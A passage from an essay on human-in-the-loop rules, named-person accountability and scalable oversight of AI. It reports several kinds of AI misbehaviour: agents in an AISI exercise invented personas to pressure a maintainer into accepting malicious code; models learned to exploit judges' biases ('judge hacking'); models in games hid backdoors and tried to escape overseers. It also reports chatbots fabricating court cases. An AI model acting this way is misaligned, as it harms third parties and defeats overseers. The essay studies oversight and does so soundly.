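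Adams-Prassl reaches a similar verdict in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He examines motives for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would rather involve people at other points than rely on a human in the loop. Workers could help shape a system before their employer uses it, individuals could challenge its decisions afterwards, and someone could regularly review its overall effects.

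In his 2025 outline, though, he suggested that lawmakers could ban automating particular decisions, such as ending someone's employment. He objects mainly to one broad rule that covers banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. People have more reason to demand an answer for a death than for a parking ticket, so this insistence makes more sense if lawmakers want someone to answer for the outcome than if they want a human only to improve accuracy.

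Governments have mostly moved in the opposite direction from these scholars. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some version of this right. The political bodies that have endorsed it together govern most of the world's population.

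Those endorsements offer very different protections. The ICML paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions. Article 22C is an example of the first, and the Platform Work Directive comes close to the last. The American endorsement is weak because the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) supported opting out only "where appropriate" and was never binding.

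### The best case for keeping it

Calibration is measured across many people, so a well-calibrated system can still be wrong about one of them. A bank's system can make predictions that are accurate on average and still mistake one baker's monthly income for her annual income. A right to a well-calibrated system would do little for her, because the bank may already have one. She needs someone who can look at her file, accept her payslips and change the result.

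Huq himself recounts a case like this, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

Sales also argues that a human can make a fair exception where the rules lead to a harsh result, which matters for welfare and social housing, and can notice relevant facts the algorithm was not trained to consider. He thinks that being heard by a fellow human has value in itself, and that a system that predicts people's behaviour from their past may fail to respect their ability to change.

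The argument about change is the weakest, since a human loan officer also looks at missed payments. The value of being heard depends on the human having time to listen, so it doesn't justify the second clerk's signature. But the argument about individual mistakes holds despite much of the evidence that reviewers add errors, if the review follows a complaint.

The bank system gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The clerk catches half of its errors but also overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions, so about 25 errors remain when she reviews every file. Suppose instead that she reviews only the files of the 60 people who complain, 6 of whom received wrong decisions. She corrects 3 of those 6 and wrongly overturns about 1 of the other 54. That leaves about 8 errors, compared with 10 if there were no clerk.

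These numbers are invented, and the result depends on wrongly refused applicants being more likely to complain than others. That is plausible, because the baker knows her own income. She can also bring evidence that the system never had, which might help the clerk catch more than half of the errors. But applicants whom the system correctly refused also have good reason to complain, and people with little time or confidence may never do so. Nobody complains about getting a loan that the bank should have refused, so the bank would need other checks for those.

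The reviewer may not have to be human. A second automated system might compare the baker's payslips with her file more reliably than a tired clerk, and people in the loan experiment thought a reassessment by the same system was about as fair as one by a different person. A human seems most valuable when nobody anticipated the applicant's problem, or when she wants an exception and not just a correction.

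This defence therefore supports a right to contest a decision before someone with the time, information and power to change it, but not a rule that a human must approve every decision in advance. Adams-Prassl also proposes ways to challenge decisions afterwards, so defenders and critics of the right disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

### Legislators' reasons and public wishes

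Lawmakers have said fairly openly why they want a human in the decision. The concerns Shany found in preambles and drafting records include arbitrary decisions, a lack of accountability, discrimination, people's inability to take part, and decisions made without empathy. Legislators appear to have had more than one purpose, since these concerns involve oversight and accountability as well as dignity and the wish to be heard.

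Laws that require a human in the decision are poor evidence of what the public wants. The EU built Article 22 on French and German laws that date from long before most people had any experience of automated decisions. The ICML paper notes that the recent proposals have had relatively little public attention. Shany adds that lawmakers who justify a right to a human decision tend not to claim broad political support for it across countries.

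A change in the law doesn't show a change in public opinion. Britain's general right to a human decision ended when new rules came into force in February 2026, but that doesn't mean people in Britain had stopped wanting one.

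## Laws that make a named person answer

Article 22 and similar rules regulate how an organisation makes a decision. Other laws leave the organisation fairly free to choose how it does the work, but hold a named person responsible if it goes wrong. For example, a chief executive has to vouch for accounts produced by thousands of employees and a lot of software, even though nobody expects her to have checked the invoices.

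Here are four rules of this kind:

| Where the rule applies | Who answers | What the person vouches for | A careful person's defence | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts in the US | Chief executive and chief financial officer | They have reviewed the report, know of nothing materially false in it, and have evaluated the company's controls | They didn't know the report was false | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
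| British finance | The senior manager in charge of the area | No particular decision, but a statement on record lists what she is responsible for | She took reasonable steps to prevent the breach | Unlimited fine, ban from the industry |
| US federal court filings | The lawyer who signs | After a reasonable inquiry, she believes the filing has a basis in law and fact | Her inquiry was reasonable | Fine, legal costs, referral to a disciplinary body |
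| US airline flights | The captain | Before departure, that the flight can be made safely | She flew with reasonable care | Loss of licence, fine |

These rules make people accountable for much more than they could check. But they also give people a reason to take precautions, because someone who was careful usually has a defence.

### Executives who vouch for the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

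Prosecutors therefore have to prove what the signer knew, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in connection with a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

In the certificate, the executives also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that these controls are designed to bring important information to their attention, and that they have recently evaluated them. An executive who signs this claims to have a system for catching errors, not to have checked every entry. A bank could ask whoever answers for its AI system to make a similar statement, which would be more believable than a claim to have read every file.

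Under one part of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer may have to repay bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if they did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the regulator hadn't accused him of taking part in the fraud. This seems fairer than imprisoning him, because he had received the money while the company was reporting false profits. It also fits Danaher's distinction between deciding who pays and deciding who deserves punishment.

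### Senior managers in British finance

The UK introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most of the financial industry. A parliamentary commission had found that top bankers avoided responsibility for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Firms now have to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, so that managers can't easily blame somebody else for a failure in their own area.

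A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in her area and she didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but before the rule took effect it changed the law so that the regulator has to prove they didn't.

A failed computer migration at the bank TSB shows how the regime might apply to AI. In April 2018 the bank moved about five million customers to a new system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its technology supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. TSB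 itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

Abarca's mistake was to accept too little evidence that the system would work, though nobody expected him to have inspected the code. By the same reasoning, a manager who installed an AI system based on the seller's accuracy figures could be held accountable if the system wrongly refused thousands of loans.

This kind of accountability can support oversight of a whole system, but a manager who expects to be judged on her precautions may also spend her time documenting them. She answers to the regulator, so the baker whose loan was refused still needs a way to complain.

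### What financial regulators said about AI in 2026

Some financial regulators have started to prefer this approach for AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard-setter, considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Regulators warned that having humans oversee individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted someone at each firm to be responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have arranged before the technology arrived.

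The two institutions' own publications are more cautious. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay on a customer's behalf. She thought "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" might be needed, but left open how customers should authorise many transactions at once and who should be liable when one is wrong or fraudulent.

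Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. But Breeden was arguing about what is practical. She didn't say that human review adds nothing when there is time for it, or that the public would be satisfied with accountability alone.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts from its advisory group on AI. In February, members said that keeping a human in the loop might become harder as firms gave agents more work, and one thought the errors might become difficult to detect. Some also worried that an emergency "kill switch" could interrupt payments across the financial system. The members included employees of banks and technology firms, which would save money if regulators stopped asking for human approval, but their worries about speed and hidden errors are consistent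 with the experiments on reviewers.

In draft guidance from June, the Financial Stability Board included human approval among several forms of oversight, along with occasional intervention, kill switches and appeals by customers. It said effective oversight requires people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also said firms should investigate if staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it called "rubber-stamping". In some cases an AI system might do the monitoring, but firms and individuals would still "retain ultimate accountability".

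The final guidance, published on 15 October, put more weight on human oversight. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB asked for closer oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must get human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes.

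Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes one official, Merkeviciute, who wants humans to check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not just at the end.

Following the FSB's advice, the baker's bank would probably have a person approve the riskiest decisions, use other checks for the rest, and name a manager who answers for all of them. The May headline therefore shouldn't be read as a decision to replace oversight with accountability.

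### Lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

Unlike a chief executive, a lawyer can usually check everything she signs. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The same rule applies whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued the airline over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca hadn't read any of the cases. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up.

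LoDuca was much like the second bank clerk, except that he could easily have looked up the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges ChatGPT named as authors of the fake decisions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He was also angry that the lawyers stood by the fake cases after others questioned them, and indicated he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

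England's High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man had cited five cases that didn't exist. The judges concluded that she had either invented them deliberately or used AI, though she denied using it. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 didn't exist.

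The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It could have started contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about who had trained and supervised her. The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent similar cases, since guidance alone hadn't worked.

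Later courts have been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at a large American law firm added citations from ChatGPT to filings without checking them, and the colleagues responsible for the filings didn't check the citations either. Judge Anna Manasco thought fines weren't deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers involved and removed them from the case. She didn't punish the firm, because she found it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct.

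Opposing lawyers don't always catch the errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and hadn't read the result before filing it. The other side asked for its legal costs, but the court refused, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

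Judges objected to the missed errors, which waste time and could distort the law. They also treated the signature as a false statement that somebody had done the research. The penalties are easier to justify than a penalty for the second clerk would be, because a lawyer who signs can find out in minutes that a case is invented.

The threat of punishment hasn't stopped people from submitting material invented by AI to courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of court decisions about such material, had recorded hundreds of them by the end of 2025. Some people will sign without checking even when checking is easy and the penalty could damage their career. Accountability may still deter others, since the database can't show how many lawyers checked their citations because they feared a fine. It also includes people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose.

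### Pilots and their autopilots

A US airline captain may sign the release for a flight only if she believes it can be made safely. Once in the air, she is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over how it flies, even on autopilot. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a case about a mid-air collision involving an army plane on autopilot, a US court held that the people in charge of the plane still had to keep a constant lookout.

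Elish and Tim Hwang studied the history of lawsuits over autopilots. Elish writes in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) that they found responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the control. They concluded that responsibility no longer matched control.

This arrangement is fairer to pilots than human sign-off is to the second clerk. A captain has years of training, can switch off the autopilot, and can break almost any flight rule in an emergency if safety requires it. On an ordinary flight, she has the time and authority to correct the autopilot.

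Human oversight works less well when the automation suddenly shuts off. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots faced alarms and contradictory readings in conditions they had rarely handled themselves. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

The official investigation blamed both poor design and insufficient training, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), but much of the press coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that the automation may have contributed to those mistakes, since pilots who mostly supervise get less flying practice.

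Keeping the pilot responsible for everything can become less fair as the autopilot improves, because she takes over less often, in harder situations and with less practice. An airline can reduce the problem by training pilots for sudden failures, but making pilots legally responsible doesn't ensure that the airline will train them.

### Foreclosure papers that nobody read

In all four areas, the law assumes that the person who answers for the work has some real influence over it. In other cases, organisations have had people sign for work they barely looked at.

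The largest scandal of this kind involved hardly any AI and followed the US housing crash. Banks had to process huge numbers of foreclosures, in which lenders take the homes of borrowers who have stopped paying. In many states, a bank employee had to swear in writing to facts such as how much the borrower owed. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said. Working full time, he could have spent at most about a minute on each.

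GMAC and other lenders suspended many foreclosures in 2010 after the practice that became known as "robo-signing" came to light. Several said the underlying facts were generally right and they only needed to correct the paperwork. They were probably right that most borrowers had missed payments.

The courts objected anyway, because a sworn statement is evidence. Stephan had sworn that he knew the facts personally, which was false even if every number in his statements was correct. Judges had relied on that claim when they let banks take people's homes. In a case over one of his statements, Maine's highest court called it "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice", although it didn't hold the lender in contempt.

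Many homeowners were more worried about errors, such as wrong fees or a foreclosure by a company that couldn't prove it owned the loan. The false statements made these errors harder to discover, since a borrower who challenged the figures had to dispute an employee's sworn statement.

The banks paid most of the money. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, much of it as help for borrowers. Many people who had lost their homes received about $1,480 each. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, went to prison for her part in a scheme that produced more than a million forged or falsely notarised documents. The scandal doesn't fit the pattern in which an organisation escapes and the person who signed takes the blame.

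Better-paid signers with more time would have made the statements true, and they might also have caught some errors. Making Stephan personally liable without giving him more time would have done neither.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described how the American health insurer Cigna handled some claims. A program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. It sent any mismatches to a Cigna doctor, who could reject a batch of claims without opening the patients' files.

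Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software that didn't use AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Nick van Terheyden owed $350 for a blood test until an outside reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to cover it.

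We don't know how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. A program that applies a sensible list could be right most of the time. But the doctors could hardly have caught the program's mistakes in 1.2 seconds, so their approval was no evidence that a refusal was right.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that a program decided instead. Their argument therefore doesn't depend only on how many errors the program made. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others go ahead, finding it plausible that Cigna had contradicted the plain wording of the plans by letting the program decide. He didn't decide whether the patients' account was true.

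Cigna's critics complained that patients may have had to pay bills the insurer should have covered, and that Cigna had presented a program's output as a doctor's judgement. Proper review could address both complaints.

California has since passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and her own doctor's recommendation.

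A doctor who never opens the file would clearly break this law. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrong refusals their doctors catch. An insurer could display the patient's history beside the AI's recommendation, give the doctor 30 seconds, and argue that she had considered everything. The FSB's draft guidance used health insurance claims as an example of decisions a human might need to approve, because accuracy matters more than speed there. The Cigna case shows why a regulator would also have to check how much time the human gets.

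### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she was looking down for much of the time before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted both the driver and Uber. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. The software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

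The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in March 2019 a prosecutor decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

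MIT Technology Review notes that the first headlines blamed Uber, but attention moved within days to the distracted driver, Vasquez. Critics objected that the wrong person was being held responsible, or at least that she shouldn't be the only one. They saw her as a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

The comparison with the second bank clerk is imperfect because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she would probably have had a chance to avoid the crash if she had been looking at the road. She seems to have deserved some of the blame. But Uber had left her alone with a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed other safeguards that might have prevented the death.

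Prosecutors may find it easier to charge the driver in a case like this because her mistake is on video and lasted a few seconds. The company's mistakes were spread over many decisions by many people, and it is hard to prove that any one was a crime. British financial rules partly address this problem by requiring firms to name the executives responsible for particular areas. If Arizona had required Uber to name an executive responsible for the safety of its test cars, investigators could have asked her what steps she took before Uber went from two people in each car to one, and whether those steps were reasonable. Prosecutors might still have charged Vasquez, but she wouldn't have been the only person who had to answer for the crash.

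## What this means for overseeing AI systems that humans cannot check

Rafaela Vasquez would probably have seen the danger if she had been watching the road. Supervisors of the newest AI systems often can't catch mistakes just by watching, because AI agents produce more work than anyone could read, and much of it is hard to judge. If the baker's bank had an AI agent rewrite its lending software, a loan officer could read the new code all week without noticing that it sometimes treats monthly income as annual income.

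Scalable oversight is meant to make limited human attention go further, usually by having other AI systems do part of the checking.

### How scalable oversight works

An AI critic reads another system's work and points out flaws. An expert might need days to find the faulty line in the bank's software, but only a minute to confirm it once a critic points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems too, so somebody still had to check the criticism. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

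In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. One might argue that the bank's software is sound, and the other that it misreads incomes. The second has to point to the line of code where this happens, and the first has to defend that line, so the judge needs to understand only the line in dispute.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate when they questioned this adviser than when they judged a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to bring up.

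Other results are less encouraging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in early experiments with reading tests, debate often didn't make judges more accurate than simpler methods did. The result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) would be awkward for companies, which would need AI judges to keep up with the volume of work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports more positive results for weak judges, so whether debate helps them may depend on the task. Human judges are vulnerable to "judge hacking", in which an AI system learns to exploit the judge's biases.

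A simpler method is for an AI reviewer to check every action before it takes effect, approve the safe ones and send the doubtful ones to a person. People can also audit a small random sample of the work thoroughly and use it to estimate how the system does on the rest.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two further methods. One checks each step of a system's reasoning, which works best in fields like mathematics, where a single step can be clearly right or wrong. The other builds a hierarchy of AI evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement. According to the paper, it is too early to rank debate and these two methods for agents in real use.

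Companies may rarely use the more elaborate methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. But AI reviewers that screen individual actions are already common.

### When the system outgrows its overseer

All these methods assume that a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this works by having AI models play four games against each other. In each game, one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to defend it.

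They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the adversary's is *A*, then:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning. That chance falls to about 24 percent if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to about 9 percent if rated 400 points lower.

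They then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 points there means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. This is how often Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

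| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. At this gap, debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Its success rate is still far higher than in the other games, but a player acting at random would almost never win those.

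The estimates in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 90 percent of the time, all three work only 73 percent of the time. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game.

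Greater ability didn't always favour the adversary. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. In the code game, adversaries gained much more from greater ability than overseers did, mainly because they more often wrote a working backdoor rather than because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the adversary.

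No human took part in these games, which used models available by early 2025. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues also point out that real attacks on software are subtler than their backdoors, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The general pattern is more believable, so a company has reason to measure its overseers again each time it installs a stronger system.

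### How much people still review

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that human approval can become a formality. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require users' permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

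According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That rate doesn't show how carefully they review, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

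An AI reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, replacing constant approval requests.

Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents work without interruption. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe commands the testers or the AI reviewer would wrongly block. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

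The same users are much less passive when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, and they reject 39 percent of plans. Some rejections may be matters of taste, but people evidently read the plans and have opinions about them. Users can see from a plan what the agent is trying to do, whereas a single command often means little out of context.

People are also still involved in building new models at Google DeepMind. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI systems now help the company's researchers design, tune and debug new models, but its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own. People can be involved without checking the AI's work, however. For example, a programmer can steer an agent by telling it what to build and changing the request when the result doesn't work, without reading any of the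 code.

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In the most serious attack, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer, who was not involved in the exercise, stopped the attack by recognising the code as malicious and refusing it.

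That maintainer was in a much better position than somebody answering a coding agent's fiftieth request. Maintainers know their project, and no code goes in without their approval. They can turn down a stranger's code without holding up their own work. AISI still considers several of the cases narrow escapes, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such an attack.

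Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that policymakers confuse human presence with human judgement. He reports from his own research that people come to rely more on systems that give direct answers, and then become worse at noticing even obvious errors. If so, a reviewer's early performance is a poor guide to her performance a year later, so a bank would need to keep testing its clerks.

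### A human who only appears to decide

Even if the bank's system is so accurate that the second clerk's signature does no damage, the signature could still wrong the baker. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) explains why by separating whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be.

Designers call a feature skeuomorphic if it imitates an older object for no technical reason, like the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call an automated system with a human face "skeuomorphic humanity". The face can be a real person, as in their example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who won't register a car because the driver's proof of insurance is on a phone rather than on paper. The driver thinks a good argument might work, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

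The driver loses a real chance to contest the decision, and may not realise it. Someone who knew a machine had made the decision would look for another way to object. The baker might spend an afternoon pleading with a clerk who can't help her, and miss the deadline for complaining to the ombudsman.

Citizens also can't properly debate whether they want machines to decide on loans or benefits if those decisions still seem to come from people. When a decision goes wrong, they may demand better clerks, even though the clerks had no influence on it.

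Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that it can be worth having a person deliver a decision. Many patients would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a person, even one who had no part in making it. But a doctor can deliver the news without pretending to have made the diagnosis. The second clerk could be just as honest and tell the baker that a machine made the decision and who can change it.

### Ten thousand actions and fifty faults

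Suppose the bank's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as changing records, writing to customers and updating software, and 50 of these actions are faulty. The bank can afford about 50 hours of human attention a day, which is the work of six or seven full-time employees.

An organization could have its reviewers approve all 10,000 of an AI system's actions, which would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. Or it could have them study a random 200 of those actions (2 percent) for 15 minutes each, which would take 50 hours.

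Even if the careful reviewers never miss a fault, they will find only one a day on average, because a 2 percent sample contains 2 percent of the faults. On more than a third of days they will find none. Hasty reviewers will catch more as long as they spot over 2 percent of the faults. If they caught 5 percent, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, they would find two or three a day.

The hasty reviewers may also block good actions. If they wrongly block one in a thousand good actions, they stop about ten a day while catching two or three bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad action does compared with delaying a good one.

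The sample becomes more useful over time. In 20 working days, the careful reviewers study 4,000 actions and find about 20 faults, so they can estimate that the agents go wrong about 0.5 percent of the time. In most months, the estimate would vary by chance only between about 0.3 and 0.7 percent. The reviewers also have 15 minutes to work out why each fault happened. If 5 of the 20 come from confusing monthly with annual income, fixing that problem prevents about a dozen faults a day from then on. Hasty approvers might refuse the same kind of fault every day without anyone asking what caused it.

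However, an audit after the fact can't undo an irreversible action. It also has only a 2 percent chance of including any particular action, so it offers little protection against one rare disaster.

Human reviewers would use the same 50 hours better if an AI reviewer chose which actions they checked. Suppose it picks out the 200 most doubtful actions of the day, and these include 40 of the 50 faulty ones. If people studied each action for 15 minutes before it took effect, they could stop up to 40 faults.

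The bank would then need to find out what the AI reviewer misses, which takes a surprising amount of work. Ten faults remain among the 9,800 actions it let through. If people spent another 10 hours a day studying 40 of those actions, chosen at random, they would find less than one fault a month on average. Finding a missed fault takes longer as the AI reviewer improves. Planting known faults would be a quicker test, if the bank could make them as subtle as the real ones.

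### Separating review from accountability

If nobody can check all the work, the bank could stop expecting one person to provide both oversight and accountability. AI-assisted review would look for errors. A named person or firm, with the power to stop the system, would answer for the results. This is how that arrangement compares with the alternatives:

| Design | Errors caught | Who answers | What an affected person can invoke |
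|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Few if she is rushed, and she may add some | Often the person who approved, even if she had no real choice | A right to meaningful review, where the law gives one |
| An AI reviewer passes doubtful actions to people | Many, but mainly of kinds the reviewer recognises | Unclear unless the firm names someone | Nothing extra |
| People audit a random sample | Few directly, but they learn how often and why the system fails | Unclear unless the firm names someone | The audit results, if the firm discloses them |
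| A human judges a debate between AI systems | Uncertain outside experiments | The judge or the firm, depending on the rules | The recorded arguments, if the firm discloses them |
| A named person or firm answers, with no set form of review | Depends on the precautions they take | That person or firm | A complaint or a claim for compensation |
| AI-assisted review and audits, plus a named person or firm who can stop the system | Many individual faults, and repeated ones once audits reveal the cause | That person or firm | An explanation and compensation, plus an appeal if the firm provides one |

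The main argument for the last design is that the approver in the first has too little time to find errors and too little power to deserve the blame for them. A senior manager, like those that British finance rules hold responsible, can hire auditors, switch the system off and decide how many actions people review, so it is fairer to ask her what went wrong.

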